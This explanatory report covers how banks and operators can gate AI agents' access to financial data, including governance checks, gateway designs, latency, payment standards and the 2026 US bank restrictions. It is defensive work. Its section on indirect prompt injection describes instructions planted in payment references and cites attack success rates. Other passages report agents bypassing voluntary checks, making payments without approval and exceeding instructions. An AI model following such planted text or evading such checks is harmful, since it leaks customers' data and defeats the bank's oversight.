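Rules that compare dates and hashes cannot determine whether "understand our customers better" means research or advertising, but a language model can try. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets employees query their company's data by chatting with an agent. The agent finds a suitable dataset, derives a purpose from the employee's question and requests access. A GPT model compares the purpose with the dataset's terms and the company's policies, then writes warnings for the person responsible for the data, who approves or rejects the request. That person can also set rules that approve certain requests automatically, such as those for non-sensitive data.

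After access has been granted, the model also checks each query, and at this stage its finding alone can block it. Tonnarelli and colleagues demonstrated this with an employee who already had access to customer data. He asked for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system refused because the terms did not allow marketing.

The refusal depended on the employee describing the campaign honestly. In an earlier demonstration, the system answered the question "Who are our top customers?" once the data's owner had approved it. An employee could ask that question, copy the answer and run the campaign anyway. Similarly, an operator that runs a budgeting agent and also sells advertising could request bank data for budgeting and use it for advertising, because the bank can judge only the purpose the operator states.

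Tonnarelli and colleagues did not measure how often the model judged correctly. They showed the system to people at an industry conference and a webinar, and 16 of them answered a survey. Ten said they would need very high reliability, with only small and rare errors, before using it. Some objected to letting language models make security decisions at all.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) found that models mostly made the expected decision in clear cases, but that some did worse on sensitive tasks. Models adapted to a user's preferences occasionally granted access that the standard model would have denied, particularly when those preferences were very permissive. About 49% of users who disagreed with a model accepted its decision after reading its reasoning. Some of them had probably made a mistake, but the figure also suggests that a bank employee who reads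 a model's recommendation first may be too ready to accept it.

Models are also open to persuasion. Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Under a policy that allowed almost anything, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did. However, Uchibeke describes that policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0, so it would have blocked any transfer. The result shows that conversation could not get past the fixed rules, but not how well the rules separated good requests from bad ones.

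Microsoft used 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, to test a model that relied only on written safety instructions, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was internal and Microsoft promotes the alternative, but the result is in line with the contest's.

A cautious bank could let a model make decisions stricter but never looser. The model might add a warning, refer a request to a person or block it, and a request would still have to pass every fixed rule before release. If planted text fooled the model, the bank would lose the model's check, but the fixed rules would still apply.

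Referral requires a reviewer, and few gate designs specify one. Uchibeke's specification includes a referral result, but his reference software does not yet implement it. The customer cannot judge a prompt-injection test, and a large bank could hardly have staff review individual reads of millions of accounts. Referral seems more practical when an operator first registers, or when an incident changes the operator's standing.

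### Where the gate can sit

The gate's position determines what it can check and whose word the bank has to accept.

| Position | What the gate can check | What escapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's API | The token, consent record and statements on every direct call | The agent behind an aggregator, unless the aggregator identifies it |
| The aggregator | The operator's evidence, once for many banks | Requests by other routes |
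| A gateway in front of the bank's tool server | The tool and arguments of each call | Calls that go straight to the bank's API |
| A gateway run by the operator | The agent's calls to every bank and every other tool | Anything the operator routes around it |

The bank's own API is the strongest place to make the release decision, because every direct request has to pass through it. If the gate is at the aggregator, operators don't have to prove the same facts to hundreds of banks, but each bank then relies on the aggregator's checks, and a fault in those checks affects all of them.

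A gateway run by the operator can do something that the bank's gate cannot. After the budgeting agent has read the transactions, such a gateway could stop it from emailing them to a stranger. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system of this kind, built around five questions: does this agent exist, what is it, may it do this, what happened, and what is it made of? In their example, a support agent wants to email a summary to another company:

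1. When the agent starts, a companion program obtains a credential for it. The credential rests on facts about the machine that the agent cannot choose, and it expires within minutes.
2. The agent's model composes the email. Before sending it, the agent must ask a central service for permission.
3. The service reads the agent's identity from the connection itself, so the agent cannot claim another. It then applies a Cedar policy and checks whether an administrator has switched the agent off.
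4. If no policy covers the action, the service refuses it. It also records the names of the fields in the request, but none of their values, so that an administrator can decide whether to write a policy.
5. If a policy permits the action, the agent sends the email. The service signs a record of the decision either way.

This sequence doesn't check the fifth question, what the agent is made of. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an agent whose software was replaced yesterday would pass every step, which is much the same problem as the swapped model in the refusal above. They are running the system in a few private pilots and describe their paper as "not an evaluation". They think a simple check inside the agent's own software is enough when its actions are few and fixed, it works within one organisation, and no outsider will need convincing. A budgeting agent reading from an outside bank meets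 none of these conditions.

An operator's gateway alone would not satisfy the bank, which would have to trust the operator to send every call through it. Uchibeke's gate has the same dependency, because the software that runs the agent must call it each time. The operator's gateway limits what happens to the data and the bank's gate decides whether to release it, so the two complement each other.

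A bank that rents its decision point from another firm must also consider what information to send, because that firm needs enough to decide. In a companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), Oswal and Cadeddu sort the fields of a request into three groups: those sent as they are, those sent only in reduced form, and those never sent. An email address, for example, is reduced to its domain, which is enough to tell whether the recipient works outside the company.

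Of 19 fields across five types of action, 11 were sent unchanged, six were sent in reduced form and two were not sent, so 42% never left in their original form. These figures came from the company's own reference policies, and a bank's share might differ. For the budgeting agent, a rented decision point would need the length of the period and the age of the test, but not the account number.

Refusing by default does not protect this information. If an administrator reclassifies a field to be sent unchanged, its data is released immediately and no request fails, so nothing alerts the bank. Oswal and Cadeddu's first attempt at reducing file names also failed. It was meant to strip identifiers, but it left `patient-record-778812` intact because the number was attached to words. They fixed it by dropping the last part of the path, and they advise removing a whole component rather than trying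 to clean it.

Tool servers might eventually share a standard way to attach a gate. The financial services interest group in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) community began with that aim, with facilitators from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank. Its *Financial Services Charter*, dated 25 June 2026, covered policy enforcement, attestations and audit records. The charter treated interceptors, software that catches tool calls in transit, as a main place to enforce policy. The group's *Financial Services Interest Group (FSIG) Bi-Weekly Meeting* (2026) still listed attestation as a topic in July.

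A later version of the charter narrows the group's scope to auditability, tracing data to its source and handling data under usage restrictions. It no longer lists policy enforcement and attestation as separate topics. The group can explore extensions but cannot sponsor changes to the Model Context Protocol itself, and a separate group handles OAuth. Banks that want a gate in front of their tool servers will probably have to define the evidence themselves for some time.

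### Delay, outages and stale evidence

Every check adds delay, and an agent makes many calls. Suppose the budgeting agent makes 120 calls in one task, and before each call the gate contacts three attesters one after another, at 200 milliseconds each. The checks take 0.6 seconds per call, or 72 seconds for the task. Contacting the attesters at the same time cuts the total to 24 seconds. Checking once for the whole task and reusing the statements cuts it to 0.6 seconds or less.

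Published measurements suggest that checking the rules takes almost no time. The fastest times, in *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), are for work done on one machine. *Securing the Agent* (2026) includes a trip to a separate server in its timing, and *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) times a fuller sequence of checks on simulated requests. At the slow end, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) times Presidio, a tool that finds and removes personal details in text. The tests used different machines and tasks, so only large differences between their times are meaningful.

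| Task | Added time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply rules locally and write two database entries | 0.006–0.030 ms | *aiAuthZ* |
| Verify one signature | About 0.09 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Fetch context, apply rules and record the result | 12.4 ms (median) | *Sovereign Agentic Loops* |
| Consult an authorization server, then apply rules to a data search | About 19 ms, of which the server trip took 14 | *Securing the Agent* |
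| Get a signed decision from a cloud service | 53 ms (median), before the caller's own network delay | Uchibeke |
| Have a language model check the content | 150–500 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Remove personal details from text | About 2,400 ms (mean) | *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* |

Most of the delay comes from network trips, language models and text cleaning. Local checks can also be slow. Uchibeke's local version took a median of 174 milliseconds, more than three times as long as his cloud service, because it started a new Python process for each decision.

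The slowest figure, 2.4 seconds per call, matters for "release less" because it would add nearly five minutes over 120 calls. The figure is uncertain, since adding a second scanner to the test reduced the average to 1.9 seconds, and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* calls that combined result preliminary. A bank can avoid most of this delay by leaving out whole fields, as the UK's "basic" permission does, because it then has no text to clean.

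Keeping a record can slow the gate too. If each signed entry depends on the one before it, each request has to wait for the one before it. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest answering the request once its entry is safely stored and signing the entry shortly afterwards, though someone could alter it undetected in between.

Outages are a separate problem. If a policy needs four attesters and each is available 99.5% of the time, all four are available about 98% of the time (0.995⁴ ≈ 0.980). In a 30-day month, each attester would be down for about 3.6 hours, but the gate would lack at least one of them for about 14 hours. This assumes that the attesters fail independently. If they all used the same cloud provider, they would tend to fail together, and the 14-hour figure would be lower.

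During those hours, a gate that refuses by default turns away every agent that needs a new statement. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this because a gate that opens when its checks fail gives no protection during the failure. Refusing could still cause problems for a US bank if the 2024 rule took effect, because timeouts would count against the 99.5% response requirement. Accepting either of two labs for the same fact would help a great deal, since two independent labs that are each available 99.5% of the time are both down only 0.0025% of the time.

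Some faults are harder to notice than an outage. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified none for fifty days while its status showed as ready. A bank could catch this kind of fault by regularly testing its gate with requests that should fail.

Reusing statements reduces delay and outages, but the statements become stale. If the bank accepts each one for five minutes and an agent makes two calls a second, up to 600 calls can go through after an attester withdraws a statement. If the bank checks governance only when it issues a ten-minute token, the number rises to 1,200.

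How much these counts matter depends on the data. The budgeting agent may collect all 90 days of transactions in its first few calls, so the next 600 add little, and even a withdrawal one second after the first release would come too late. With a vendor of live share prices, 600 calls return 600 new prices. With a credit bureau, they could return files on 600 people, so the bureau has good reason to ask for fresh evidence with each file.

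Oswal and Cadeddu's service checks a kill switch on every request, so an administrator's decision takes effect on the agent's next action. This protects the bank only against faults it already knows about, because a lab or regulator that discovers one still has to tell the bank. Hawkins therefore prefers short expiry times, which work even if no message arrives, since an attester that stops issuing statements has in effect withdrawn its approval. The bank could combine the two methods by checking its own list of suspended agents on each call, which is quick, and asking outside attesters for new statements every few minutes.

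### Data released on payment: x402

Some providers need no evidence about the customer or the operator. x402 is a payment standard for web requests, named after the web's "402 Payment Required" response. Canton (2026), in *Who told the agent it could spend?*, shows how it could work at a gateway in front of MCP tools. Applied to a vendor of share prices, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The agent calls the price tool.
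2. The gateway replies with a 402 response that states the fee.
3. The agent passes the fee to its wallet, software that holds the money and the user's spending limits. If the amount and recipient fit those limits, the wallet creates a proof of payment.
4. The agent repeats the call with the proof attached.
5. The gateway verifies the proof, collects the fee and passes the call to the tool, which returns the price.

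Cloudflare notes that the caller needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or credentials. This suits data the vendor would sell to anyone, but not account records, where payment is not evidence that the customer agreed, or credit files, which require a lawful purpose. Even with share prices, a paid request does not show that the buyer accepts limits on passing the data on.

Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a market with paying agents needs a way to establish who authorised each action and what mandate limited it. In Canton's version, the gateway partly meets this need by checking the agent's token as well as the payment, so x402 becomes one check among several. Version 2 of x402 also formalised "extensions", which could carry an agent's attestations if vendors and operators agreed on a format.

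Hawkins proposes stronger evidence of permission to spend. His draft ties the permission to a key that an agent creates inside protected hardware and that cannot leave it. Before settling a payment, the payment service checks that the hardware evidence is fresh, that the running software matches the approved version, that the payment is within the limits for a single payment and for total spending, and that a public log records the permission. If any check fails or cannot finish, the service does not settle the payment.

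This would catch an operator that had replaced the approved software, but Hawkins stresses that it does not show that the approved software is correct. The draft is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 7 February 2027, and no standards body has adopted it. Hawkins runs a payment service built on similar ideas, but the service does not implement the draft as written.

The draft also covers only the right to spend. An agent could prove that it may pay up to £5 and still have no permission to read the account it is paying to see. A provider that charges for sensitive data should complete its governance checks before it quotes a price, so that an agent does not pay for data it cannot have. Canton's gateway already checks the agent's token before it sends the 402 response.

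## What happens after the data has been read

Suppose the budgeting agent passes every check and the bank releases 90 days of transactions. The operator now holds a copy that the bank cannot see, and the gate does not run again when the agent uses that copy, because the agent sends no new request to the bank. The agent could combine the transactions with records from a second bank and work out something that neither set shows alone, such as the customer's total debt. It could save a summary in its long-term memory and keep it after the operator deletes the transactions. It could pass the transactions to the categorising agent, or use them to judge whether the customer would accept a more expensive loan, a purpose not stated in the consent.

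### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations arise from a sequence of steps. A database read and an email to an outside address are each harmless on their own, but an email sent after the read may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal it.

For example, an investment bank uses an information barrier to separate staff who know about pending deals from staff who trade. Suppose the bank is advising on an unannounced takeover of a listed company, here called Northmoor. One of the bank's AI agents has permission to read deal files and licensed share prices and to message colleagues.

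| Step | Permission check | Rule over the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent reads the Northmoor deal file to prepare a meeting | Allow | Allow, and record that the agent holds deal-side data |
| 2. It reads Northmoor's share price | Allow | Allow, since prices belong to neither side |
| 3. It messages the trading desk that Northmoor looks cheap | Allow | Block, because the agent holds deal-side data and the desk is on the other side |

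The message doesn't mention the deal, so a filter that scans outgoing text for secrets would probably let it through. The same message would be harmless from an agent that had read only the share price.

Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function that runs before each step:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and tools.
- P is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its input and output.
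- s\* is the step the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read data from one side of a barrier.

The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. In the Northmoor case, it is 0 for the two reads and 1 for the message. An ordinary permission check is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step. Written instructions to the agent do not fit the formula, because they make a bad step less likely but cannot stop it.

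Like the gate's fixed rules, the function always gives the same answer to the same inputs. For most rules it doesn't need to reread the whole path each time, because the software can keep a few running values, such as the most sensitive data read so far, the number of steps taken and whether a person has approved anything.

When several rules apply, their results combine into one score, the chance that the step breaks at least one of them:

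v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The organisation then sets thresholds for letting the step proceed, pausing it for a person or a correction, or blocking it. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping expected violations under a fixed budget. Useful work is part of the aim because software that blocked everything would otherwise score perfectly.

The formula could block a step that no single rule would have stopped, since ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65. It also treats the rules as independent, so it would overstate the risk when several rules are triggered by the same fact. The budget counts only the score at a task's last step. Under the paper's example rules, a leak that got through halfway would count as zero if the agent's last step was harmless.

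*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains no experiments, and all three authors work at Kyvvu, the company whose software it describes. The software's scores are still only rough measures of severity because nobody has enough data to turn them into real probabilities. But the argument about sequences doesn't depend on the scores, and most useful rules would be yes-or-no checks like the barrier.

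Tracking the whole sequence of actions is harder when it spans several agents or organisations. If the first agent asks a second one to message the trading desk, the deal file does not appear in the second agent's path, and only a shared record connects the two. Inside one bank, a single team can maintain that record. But the budgeting agent reads from several banks and runs on its operator's servers, so each bank sees only its own part. Kaptein and colleagues leave agents that cross organisations to future research. Banks could pool their logs, but this would create a detailed record of each customer's financial life, which is itself a serious privacy risk.

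### When the data contains instructions

Planted text can make a permitted read the first step in a harmful sequence of actions, even when the operator and customer are both honest. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the text reaches the agent through data it reads, not from its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists database records, API responses, web pages, emails and documents among the possible carriers.

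A bank's response can carry an attack in a payment reference. The bank's signature proves where the response came from, but the agent cannot tell from the signature whether text a stranger wrote in it is safe to act on.

Published failure rates vary widely. The survey cites earlier benchmarks in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models. In the newer *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, while a simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. The models tested included small, older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, which completed 62.6% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 77.5% without an attack. An attack that fails to hijack an agent may therefore still keep it from completing its task.

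A public competition better shows what determined people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack passed a test of concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. They could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its capability did.

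The strongest models now resist prompt injection much better. In results reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, the most robust model compared, 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. On the same test, the 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect attacks rises from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one attack in 480 still succeeds. OpenAI measured this with its own automated attacker and trained the model using the same approach, so outside attackers may find weaknesses that the test missed.

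The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. Success rates differed by about a factor of ten across the four settings Anthropic tested.

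A properly certified agent can still follow planted instructions. The example condition for the budgeting agent requires it to follow fewer than 1% of them. An agent that performed like Opus 5 would pass if the lab tried each attack once and fail if the lab tried each one 15 times. If an operator's agents met 100,000 hostile messages in a year, a 0.2% success rate, which would pass, would mean about 200 hijacked tasks. Real attacks might be weaker or newer than the ones in the test, so the actual number could be lower or higher.

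Rules over sequences of actions help here because they apply regardless of why the agent proposes an action. If the agent has read transactions and then proposes to email an unknown address, an external rule can block the email even if the model has been fooled. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules scores each outgoing transfer by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If sensitivity is rated from 0 to 5, any outside message from an agent that has read level 4 data would score 0.8. An operator that rents its model would need an exception for the supplier, since every call to the model sends data outside the firm.

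The protection fails if the agent can avoid the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced checks, which every step must pass through, from voluntary ones, which the agent calls itself and could skip. An agent that can write and run code may be able to send data by a route that the checking software doesn't monitor, so they recommend restricting that ability in high-risk uses.

### Having a record does not authorise acting on it

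An agent can also misuse data without an attacker. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on 50 banking tasks over 1,600 attempts. The models often read the right information but used it incorrectly, reached accepted decisions without doing the required work, and made payments without a matching approval. The tasks are private to keep them out of training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

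*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) held the model fixed, changed the software around it and found that compliance with banking conduct rules varied. Most rule families were easy for the agent in nearly every version. Failures were concentrated in rules that required it to count days, such as the 14-day window for withdrawing from a credit agreement. Adding a reviewer raised correct handling of unauthorised transactions from 68.8% to 87.5% but left the withdrawal rule at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer made the same mistake about dates.

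*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the step from information to action. In one failure it describes, a customer service agent quoted a fee from a generic schedule, although the customer's fee depended on her account tier. The schedule was genuine, but the agent had no current record of her tier and so had no basis for a commitment about her account.

Their system, SAGE-Fin, separates knowing something from being allowed to act on it:

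1. Fixed software turns the agent's proposal into a structured request, which states the kind of statement or action, its scope and the evidence it needs. It rejects a proposal that it cannot parse.
2. The system compares the required evidence with what it has. Missing or outdated items go on a list called "coverage debt", so fluent wording cannot hide them.
3. A controller sets the most the agent may do under current conditions. For trading, the levels run from blocked, through diagnostic and educational statements and simulated trades, to small live trades. Strong evidence on one point cannot make up for missing evidence on another.
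4. If the request fits within the limit, the system issues a permit for that exact message, trade or policy. The permit has an expiry time and lists the conditions that must still hold when the agent uses it.
5. At the moment of use, the system rebuilds the request and checks everything again. If a condition has changed, it refuses, and the agent must apply for a new permit.

Tang and colleagues call these permits "receipts", although they authorise a future act rather than record a past one. Other receipts in the system only record progress, such as the firm having set aside money for a trade, and can never authorise the trade itself.

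Step 5 made a visible difference in the tests. The full rules reject 587 of the 616 test cases. A version that checked only when it issued a permit would have approved 61 of those 587, and a fixed checklist would have approved 294. The full system also refused all eight cases designed to test the recheck, in which a permit was valid when issued but conditions then worsened.

These figures are weak evidence of safety in practice, because Tang and colleagues wrote both the rules and the correct answers. The prototype agreed with the reference version on all 616 cases, which shows that the software follows its own rules. Tang and colleagues also report using one part of the system, the check on messages to customers, on a real digital-asset platform, where a separate team reviewed it very favourably, but they published no error rates. The prototype does not stop an agent from using the same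 permit twice for the same action, and the system cannot control actions that bypass it.

Under this approach, the budgeting agent would need two decisions. The bank's gate decides whether it may read the transactions. The operator's software would then decide, each time, whether the agent may tell the customer that she can afford a holiday, or tell anyone else anything about her. A balance from last week might be recent enough for explaining her past spending but too old for telling her what she can afford today.

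### Compliant agents that discriminate together

Some harms don't appear in any single agent's path. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows one in a lending simulation. The researchers work at Santander's AI lab, but the data is synthetic and they don't claim that the bank runs such a system.

They simulated 200 automated credit components that assess applicants from two groups. The groups are equally creditworthy on average. People in one group have "thin files", meaning little borrowing history, so estimates of their creditworthiness are noisier. The noise is 0.65 for them and 0.30 for everyone else. Each component is cautious about uncertainty and subtracts a margin:

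score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

λ measures how cautious the component is. At λ = 0.3, the margin is 0.195 for a thin-file applicant and 0.09 for others. At λ = 1, the margins would be 0.65 and 0.30, so the difference between the groups more than triples although nobody's creditworthiness has changed.

A fairness check on each component's decisions requires that two applicants with the same score in the same context get the same answer. All the components respond to a shared signal about loan losses, which makes them more cautious over the 400 steps of the simulation. On average over 20 runs, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although every decision passed the check.

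De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then added a monitor that tracked the approval gap across all the components. When the gap exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and moved the others back towards balance. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

The simulation proves only that passing every individual check doesn't guarantee an acceptable overall result, and the authors claim no more than that. Its components are formulas rather than AI agents, and they exchange no information. One very cautious lender using the same formula for everybody would produce a similar gap, so the result comes more from noisy data and a shared signal than from any interaction between agents. The monitor also sees the gap directly and without delay, and the simulation doesn't measure what the correction costs the lender.

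A second simulation tested how early two monitors could warn of a violation. One compared the overall mix of decisions with the expected mix, and the other counted only prohibited actions. The first gave its warning a median of 65 steps before the violation, and the second a median of 12 steps before. The researchers had built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted before harmful ones, which favours the first monitor.

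A credit bureau's gate could verify every lender's purpose, identity and controls, and the lenders could still collectively shut out applicants with little credit history. The bureau sees who requests files but usually not who gets a loan. Each lender can check its own approvals if it has reliable information about which group applicants belong to. Only a regulator or another body with data from many lenders could see the whole pattern.

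### Controls that complement the gate

Several measures can limit what happens after release. They differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Measure | What the provider can enforce | What depends on the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller releases | Which accounts, dates and fields leave | Use of whatever the provider did release |
| Answers computed by the provider | Which questions it answers, and in how much detail | Use of the answers |
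| Rules over sequences | Limits on the calls it receives | Every step after release, and reads from other providers |
| Deletion | Refusing new data to an operator that broke its promise | The deletion itself, including copies at suppliers |
| Revocation | Ending access to new data | Stopping the use of data already copied |

Releasing less data is the strongest measure because nobody can leak data they never received. If the budgeting agent asked only for outgoing payments, the names and account numbers of people who had paid the customer would stay at the bank. Leaving out payment references would also remove one place where attackers can plant instructions, although the agent would have less information about what some payments were for.

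The bank could go further and calculate the totals itself, then send the agent only the results. Suppose the customer made 240 payments in the 90 days and each record has six fields, which makes 1,440 values. To explain why her account runs out before payday, the agent might need only her monthly spending in eight categories, which is 24 numbers, plus the dates her salary arrived. Totals also contain no free text, so they can't carry planted instructions.

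Giving an agent computed answers instead of records has drawbacks. The agent could see that a customer spent more on subscriptions in September but couldn't find the direct debit responsible. It would also inherit any mistake in the bank's categories. A sensible arrangement would give the agent totals first and let it request particular records when it needs to explain a total, with the gate checking those requests. The bank would also need to limit how finely agents can divide the totals, since many overlapping questions could together reveal individual payments. Where the law gives customers a right to share their records, a bank could offer totals as an option but probably couldn't refuse to release the records.

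A vendor of licensed market data could run an agent's calculation on its own machines and return the result without the price feed. A credit bureau could supply a score instead of a file, so the agent never sees a person's borrowing history. But the simulation of thin-file applicants is a reason for caution about scores. If many lenders rely on one score that marks people down for uncertainty, they will all turn away the same people.

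A provider can enforce rules over sequences of actions only for the actions it can see. A bank can cap the total period of data released under one consent, which stops an agent from exceeding the limit by asking for a little more each time, but it cannot connect those reads to an email the agent sends afterwards. An operator's gateway can, so the bank may want evidence that the operator runs one and that the agent cannot bypass it.

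Deletion depends almost entirely on the operator. The 30-day limit in the example conditions would have to cover the operator's database, the model supplier's logs, the agent's memory and anything the categorising agent kept. The agent's own notes are easy to overlook. If it has written "pays a clinic every month" in its memory, deleting the transactions leaves the most sensitive part behind. An operator can encrypt stored data and destroy the key on the 30th day, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. But the agent must decrypt the transactions to use them, and any notes or copies it makes from the readable version survive. The bank can't test for copies it doesn't know about, so it can only require an audit and cut off an operator after evidence of a breach.

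Revocation stops new reads, but the operator keeps whatever the agent has already read. The recheck in SAGE-Fin suggests a partial answer. The operator could make active consent a condition of every use, and its software would check the consent's status with the bank before the agent used the data again. The bank could make that status easy to query, but only the operator's software can act on the answer. If the operator has already sent the data to another company's agent, that company would need to run the same check, and the bank may not know about that company.

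## What gates cost, and the 2026 dispute over agents in US bank accounts

Every gate turns away some people it should admit, and the organisation that runs it may gain from doing so. Both problems became public in October 2026, when several large US banks restricted AI agents that sign in to customers' accounts. The banks' rules are cruder than the gate in the worked example, because they depend mostly on how an agent gets in and whether it can move money, and hardly at all on how its operator runs it. The dispute still shows how a bank's choice of which agents to admit affects customers and competitors.

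### Who blocked what

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and he named Muse among them. Citigroup, Charles Schwab and Bank of America described their own restrictions the same week. On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks were finding agents inside accounts, and that Morgan Stanley had begun to block them. By December the positions were these:

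| Institution | What it blocks | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that sign in with a customer's password | Read-only data through aggregators such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that sign in or make transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only data through certain open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents that sign in or try to move money | Planned connections for reading balances and doing research |
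| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | Press reports mention no approved route |
| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits | Balances, through authorised connections |
| PNC | Transactions by outside agents, unless PNC specifically permits them | The reported clause covers only transactions |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but it may restrict particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

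National Law Review counts four hard blocks and treats Wells Fargo as the exception, but its table lists only Wells Fargo and three institutions with blocks, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab. Morgan Stanley's block is a fourth, but it became public two days after the week the article covers.

Bank of America is harder to classify, but its position sounds more like a pause than a permanent ban. The Paypers (2026) reports that the bank will limit agents until it has rules on who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The bank wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved.

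The known scale of the problem is small. Schwab has tens of millions of accounts, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the attempts it blocks in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, Wurster attributes the low number to people not using agents that way in their financial lives. His count includes only agents that Schwab noticed, and an agent that behaves like a patient human might escape it. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms, so its block appears to be a precaution.

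Axios also reported that some agents had phoned bank call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions. Its reporter said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many cases just involved customers handing over a username and password. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The word "unauthorised" is also disputed. Gulf News reports that a banking source told Reuters the word does not automatically apply when the account holder chose to share the login.

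### What the terms say

Besides blocking agents, the banks have rewritten their customer agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

JPMorgan's revised Digital Services Agreement forbids outside services, including AI tools and aggregators, from using customers' login details. If a customer shares them anyway, the bank can treat the service's instructions as hers, even when the agent makes a mistake or does something she never asked for. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October as the date the agreement took effect, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027 for the terms on AI agents.

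Chase's separate Terms of Use come closest to setting a governance condition. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes them as requiring agents to identify themselves, label all their traffic "clearly and deterministically", and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Chase can still end an agent's access at any time. Together, the two documents seem to leave room for labelled agents to use some approved route, but not to log in with a password.

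Citi added a section on AI agents to its online agreement in November. According to More, Citi may treat an agent's actions as authorised even if the agent misinterpreted the customer's instructions or exceeded its authority. The same applies if the login details leak from the AI service. Citi says it need not investigate whether an action went against the customer's instructions, subject to applicable law, and it may cut off an agent without notice.

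Much of this is older than AI agents. An earlier Citi agreement, *Terms & Conditions*, already treated any access with valid codes as authorised, whoever used them. A Citi spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* describes the November change as giving "greater clarity". According to the article, customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability, so the rule favours the bank's software over its rivals'.

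Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November, matter most for agents that read data. The bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that a customer who uses an outside AI tool authorises the bank to share the information the tool needs. The provider's privacy terms then govern that information. If the budgeting agent's operator sold the customer's transactions, her protection would depend on the operator's terms. The bank's summary says that it "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. National Law Review describes the full clause more strongly, saying it treats all agent-initiated transactions as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor agents.

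The bank already had a similar rule for people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) holds a customer responsible for transactions by delegates, the people she allows to use her account, "including those you did not want or intend". But a delegate gets a separate username and password, and some users can have permission only to view balances and transactions. A bank that can issue a view-only login to a customer's bookkeeper could in principle issue one to her agent. The bank could then see what the agent did, and she could cancel its access without changing her own password. The summary of the November terms doesn't mention any such login for agents.

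Bank of America relies on a warning that customers should never give their password to an AI tool and that those who do are responsible for the activity that follows. Customers who have already shared a password should change it and check their recent transactions. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports similar warnings from Ally and Citizens, and describes the PNC agreement that takes effect in December.

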